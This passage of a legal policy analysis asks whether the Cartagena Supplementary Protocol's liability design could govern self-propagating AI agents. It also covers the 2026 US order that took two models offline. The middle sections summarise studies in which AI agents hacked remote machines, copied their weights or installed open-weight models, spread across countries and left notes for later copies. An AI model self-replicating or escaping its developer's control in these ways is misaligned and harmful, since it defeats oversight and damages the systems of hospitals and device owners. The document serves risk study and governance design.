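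The matter then went to the parties' meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, that October. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that delegates adopted eight decisions under the Cartagena Protocol on 23 October. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists risk assessment of LMOs among the subjects of governments' decisions but does not mention liability or the Supplementary Protocol. This does not prove that the parties ignored the subject, since a press release leaves out most of what a two-week conference decides, but they evidently did not treat it as one of the main results.

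### Use against an operator

The official figures do not show whether any authority has ever used the treaty's central power, which is to order an operator to prevent or repair damage. The 2022 analysis counts the laws that require response measures and the authorities that may order them, but not the orders issued.

The closest the analysis comes to evidence of use is on civil liability. Nine parties reported that court rulings had recognised damage from LMOs, and five of them reported that legislation had too. But these answers were about victims' claims, which the treaty largely leaves to existing law, and the analysis does not describe the cases or connect them to the treaty.

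One of the most expensive accidents with a modified crop helps explain why orders might be rare. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced that the country's commercial long-grain rice contained traces of LLRICE601, an unapproved herbicide-tolerant variety belonging to Bayer. Field trials of the variety had ended years earlier. Japan stopped importing US long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests, and prices fell. Thousands of growers sued Bayer in American courts, and in 2011 the company agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle.

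The Supplementary Protocol would not have helped those growers, even if it had existed in 2006 and the United States had been a party. Bayer's rice had contaminated their crop inside the country, so their claim did not involve damage from a transboundary movement. Contaminated rice did reach other countries, but only unmilled rice, which can sprout, would have counted as an LMO; milled white rice would not. The protocol also requires significant damage to biodiversity, and there was no sign of any. American regulators approved the variety in November 2006, after concluding that it posed no significant environmental risk. The losses were entirely commercial, because customers did not want the rice, and civil courts were the right place to recover them.

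One accident cannot establish a pattern, but it fits the simplest explanation for a lack of orders, that little of the harm so far meets the treaty's definition. Most international trade in LMOs consists of maize and soybeans for food and animal feed, and these plants rarely survive for long without cultivation. Even if a laboratory found a modified gene in a wild relative of a crop, an authority that shared Mexico's view of gene flow would have no reason to act until it could also show ecological harm significant enough to meet the treaty's threshold.

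Low membership only partly explains why the protocol has been applied so little. The EU, Japan and Mexico are all parties, and all import large quantities of modified crops from countries that are not, so the rules could have applied to plenty of shipments. Timing matters more, because the rules cover no movement that began before 2018, and ecological damage can take longer than that to become visible.

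Weak monitoring is harder to rule out. In Nairobi, Peru said that 80% of Cartagena parties still lack the capacity to identify modified organisms, and Vanuatu said that almost three-quarters have insufficient or no national money for biosafety. The draft decision from that meeting lists missing laboratory equipment, too few trained staff, porous borders and poor access to the reference samples that laboratories need to recognise new varieties. These figures cover all Cartagena parties, and the Supplementary Protocol's mostly European members are probably better equipped. An absence of orders in Germany or Japan would be reasonable evidence that nothing serious had happened, but in Guinea-Bissau or Liberia, both members since 2018, it could just as easily mean that nobody had the means to check for damage.

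## Whether the design suits self-propagating AI

Each copy of a self-propagating AI needs either the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a connection to a computer that holds them. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another machine, and staying there for a long time. In 2025 the team tested five leading models, which succeeded on many components but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

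### What current systems can do

Tests that the security lab Palisade Research published in May 2026 went further. They involved AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks on a computer. The agents broke into remote machines, installed working copies of themselves and attacked more machines from there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. One agent ran on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, which anyone can run or alter because its developer has published the weights. It left copies in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes to spread from one machine to the next.

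The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the researchers also told the agents to replicate. One outside specialist it quotes thought the result was closer to automated hacking than to "machine life". The instruction to replicate matters less for liability than it might seem, because a person who tells an agent to spread can do as much damage as an agent that spreads unprompted.

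A copy also needs computing power. Import AI (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built it to run open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, and it used powerful processors of the kind found in data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They ran a small Google model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the only open-weight model to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

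*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right that the small models failed and that nobody tested them against real defences. But many household devices have poor defences too, and a government that wants a liability treaty cannot wait for a convincing outbreak, because the Supplementary Protocol took more than six years to negotiate and another seven to enter into force.

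### Existing AI liability law

Nobody appears to have proposed the Supplementary Protocol as a model for AI. The closest work is *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), which looks for lessons in nuclear power, vaccine injuries and financial crises but does not mention the Protocol. Tran argues that debate about AI liability remains mostly national, although developers, users and victims are often in different countries.

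The European Union has gone furthest, with a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to sue, and only individuals can claim, so a hospital with infected servers could not. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data not used professionally. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

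Regulators can also impose fines, which under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), a draft by the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a working group of a United Nations forum, calls penalties like these "administrative liability". In the Supplementary Protocol, the term means a duty to prevent or repair damage. A fine can deter a developer, but it does not oblige anyone to remove an agent from a hospital's servers.

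### The case for copying the design

The treaty cannot apply to AI, because AI models are not living organisms and the computer systems they might harm, such as hospital servers, are not part of biodiversity. A new agreement would have to redefine damage, perhaps as a significant adverse effect on computer systems and the services that depend on them, but it could keep the rest of the design.

Under Article 5, the operator must act as soon as damage is sufficiently likely. Early action suits self-propagating software, which is very hard to delete once it has spread to millions of machines. No victim has to sue, which matters when an outbreak affects many device owners but costs each too little to justify a lawyer. Tran points out that opaque AI systems also make it hard for claimants to prove what went wrong. An authority with its own technical staff would be better placed to prove it, and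 could start the clean-up at once and recover the cost later.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in Country A develops an AI agent that searches its clients' networks for security flaws. A user in Country B removes the limits on which machines the agent may enter. The agent then copies itself onto a hospital's servers in Country C and a university's servers in Country D, and the hospital has to cancel operations. All four countries belong to an agreement that follows the Supplementary Protocol's design but defines damage to include damage to computer systems.

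Whether A's authority can stop the copies depends on where the weights are. If the company hosts the model, the weights stay on its servers in A, and the copies in C and D only send requests to those servers. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) explains that the agent and its replicas then stop when the developer shuts down the server. One order from A's authority would therefore be enough to stop them all. If the model is open-weight, each copy can hold its own weights, and nothing in A can switch it off.

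Hosting is not a complete safeguard, though. The hosted models in Palisade's tests, including versions of Claude and GPT, could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen on the target machines. If the agent in the hypothetical did the same, the company could cut off its own model within minutes, but Qwen would keep running in the hospital.

### Identifying an operator

Once the agent has spread, neither the developer in A nor the user in B controls the copies in the way the treaty expects an operator to. Tran thinks it may be nearly impossible in practice to choose whom to hold liable in a fragmented industry, since several firms may have contributed to one system and the last to contribute may be a start-up.

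The gene-drive example raised the same difficulty, which the treaty's list of roles partly solved. An AI agreement could name the developer, the publisher of the weights, anyone who alters the model and anyone who launches it. But the drafters would have to use the word "control" carefully. The hospital has more direct control over the copies than anyone else because it can unplug its own servers, so a loosely written law could treat it as the operator even though it is the victim.

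The user's alterations also make it unclear whether the agent in C is still the company's. Negotiators in Nagoya could not agree on a similar point about products made from LMOs. The Policy Network favours a "chain of responsibility" that puts more of the burden on the companies that make the underlying models. That is reasonable for a hosted model, since the company can see how customers use it and close their accounts. For an open-weight model, it would make the developer responsible for what anyone does with a downloaded copy, and careful developers might stop publishing while careless ones continued. A fairer rule would put the first duty on the person who altered or launched the agent, and involve the developer only if the published model could already spread without the alteration. Tests like RepliBench could help determine whether it could.

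### Tracing the border crossing

Modified seed usually crosses a border with a shipper and paperwork, but Palisade's agent moved between countries as easily as between machines in the same region. The researchers warned that shutting down such an agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare". In the hypothetical, D's copy might have come from B or C, and its weights from a public website in a fifth country.

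Under the treaty, an authority must link the damage to the organism but need not reconstruct its route, which is less than this objection assumes. C's investigators could compare the weights on the hospital's servers with published ones. An exact copy would match, and an altered one would often still resemble the model it came from. This would identify the model and therefore its developer, but not who launched the agent, since thousands of people may have downloaded the model. To find the user, C would need server records from B, but the Supplementary Protocol has no procedure for obtaining evidence abroad.

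A hosted model, by contrast, can do damage in C without its weights leaving A. An AI agreement should therefore apply whenever the operator and the damage are in different countries, whether or not the model has moved.

### Measuring damage

Tran lists AI harms that no authority could measure against a baseline, such as cultural erosion and the gradual effects of biased systems. An agreement limited to self-propagating AI could leave these out. For the damage it did cover, baselines would often be better than those for wild species. A hospital, for example, knows how many operations it performed last month, and its backups record what was on its servers before the AI agent arrived.

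Household devices are a harder case. The owner of a television box may never notice that it is running part of a model, and each box loses only a little speed and electricity. Few authorities would call that loss significant, but a million boxes could support an attack on a bank. The agreement would have to let authorities add up small effects across many machines. It should also let them treat an idle copy as making damage likely, because having to wait until the copy did harm would remove the main advantage of the treaty's design.

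### Stopping the spread

Palisade also built a simulator, in which the AI made 13,000 copies of itself within twelve hours. The lab presents this as an upper limit, since the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. Zhou and Freeman expect an outbreak on household devices to be slower, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Even if the number doubled only every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month, and an authority could easily take that long to identify the operator and evaluate the damage.

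The operator's duty to act without waiting for an order is the best answer to the problem of speed. The company in A would have to warn others and close the user's account as soon as it learned of the hospital's trouble. Software is also easier to remove than a gene drive, because the hospital can wipe its servers and restore them from backups.

But clean servers can be infected again, and the agent may cope with new environments. One small model in Anthropic's tests ran on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate on one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. To stop an outbreak, device makers would have to issue security updates, internet providers would have to block traffic, and owners would have to disconnect machines. None of them is an operator, so the treaty gives the authority no power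 over them. An AI agreement would need to add emergency powers over third parties, with compensation for losses caused by obeying.

A government order to a developer can quickly take a model out of use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but did not require a general shutdown, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers the same day to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

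A single letter to Anthropic removed two models from use worldwide because the company held the weights and controlled access to them. If copies had been running on servers in C and D, the letter would not have stopped them. Nor would it have worked against Qwen or GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can already download. The order also depended on American jurisdiction over Anthropic. A foreign government could have blocked the models on its own territory, but it could not have made the company withdraw them everywhere.

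The procedure was poor. Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the government's security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), although the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a clear legal process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The legal basis was also doubtful, because export rules apply only to exports. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the outputs foreigners might have obtained did not exist yet, and that the department's export bureau has said such potential access does not count as an export. The Supplementary Protocol's rules on reasons and review would have given Anthropic stated reasons to appeal against. They need not slow an emergency order, since the authority can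 act while an appeal is pending.

### Finding an operator who can pay

The user in B may be anonymous or have no money. The company in A may be rich, but if the model is open-weight, its publisher could equally be a group of volunteers. C's authority could clean the hospital's servers and be unable to recover the cost from anyone.

Nuclear law deals with this by channelling, which means victims claim only against the reactor's operator, whoever was at fault. Several sources of money back the operator. Tran describes the Paris Convention, a European treaty that calls for at least €700 million in private insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor is, and €300 million from member states together. The Policy Network also cites nuclear law as a precedent for combining private liability, state guarantees and pooled industry money, but does not work out how this would apply to AI.

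Tran is more cautious. Reactor operators are large companies with fixed sites, while many firms that build on AI models are small. Compulsory insurance on the nuclear scale could exclude poorer countries. State guarantees could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the profits, which is harder to defend for a commercial chatbot than for a vaccine. Insurers have begun to sell cover for chatbot errors, but these policies work because the victim and the loss are easy to identify.

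Channelling would suit the few large companies that host the most capable models, since they resemble reactor operators in size and in their control of a dangerous installation. It would not help with the open-weight agent in the hospital. A pooled fund could pay even if nobody identified the user, but the companies able to finance it would often be paying for damage from models they did not make. They would resist, and governments would have to decide whether those companies should pay anyway because their industry creates the risk.

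### Getting developers' home states to join

The Supplementary Protocol's low membership is discouraging. Neither the United States nor China is a party, and the developers of nearly all the models in these experiments are based in those two countries. Tran expects their rivalry to make agreement on AI liability even harder, because each has reasons to protect its own industry and leave other countries to bear the damage.

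They do have more at stake than the crop exporters did. Modified maize that harms a wild plant in Mexico does no damage in Iowa, but an agent that spreads through servers in C can reach A within the hour. The June order also showed that the United States will restrain one of its own companies when it sees a threat to its security. But acting when it chooses is very different from accepting a duty to make that company pay for harm to a hospital abroad.

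Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, a state that stayed out of a treaty would still have this duty. But the principle's legal force is disputed, and a duty to prevent extinction would not compensate the hospital for its servers.

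Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, may provide a place to negotiate. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The proposed subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not liability. Disclosure would still help an authority like C's, which needs to learn quickly what the developer in A already knows.

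C and D could also begin without A. They could require any company offering their residents a hosted model to appoint a local representative, keep money in the country and obey clean-up orders. A company that wanted customers there would have a reason to comply, but the user in B and the publisher of a free model would not.
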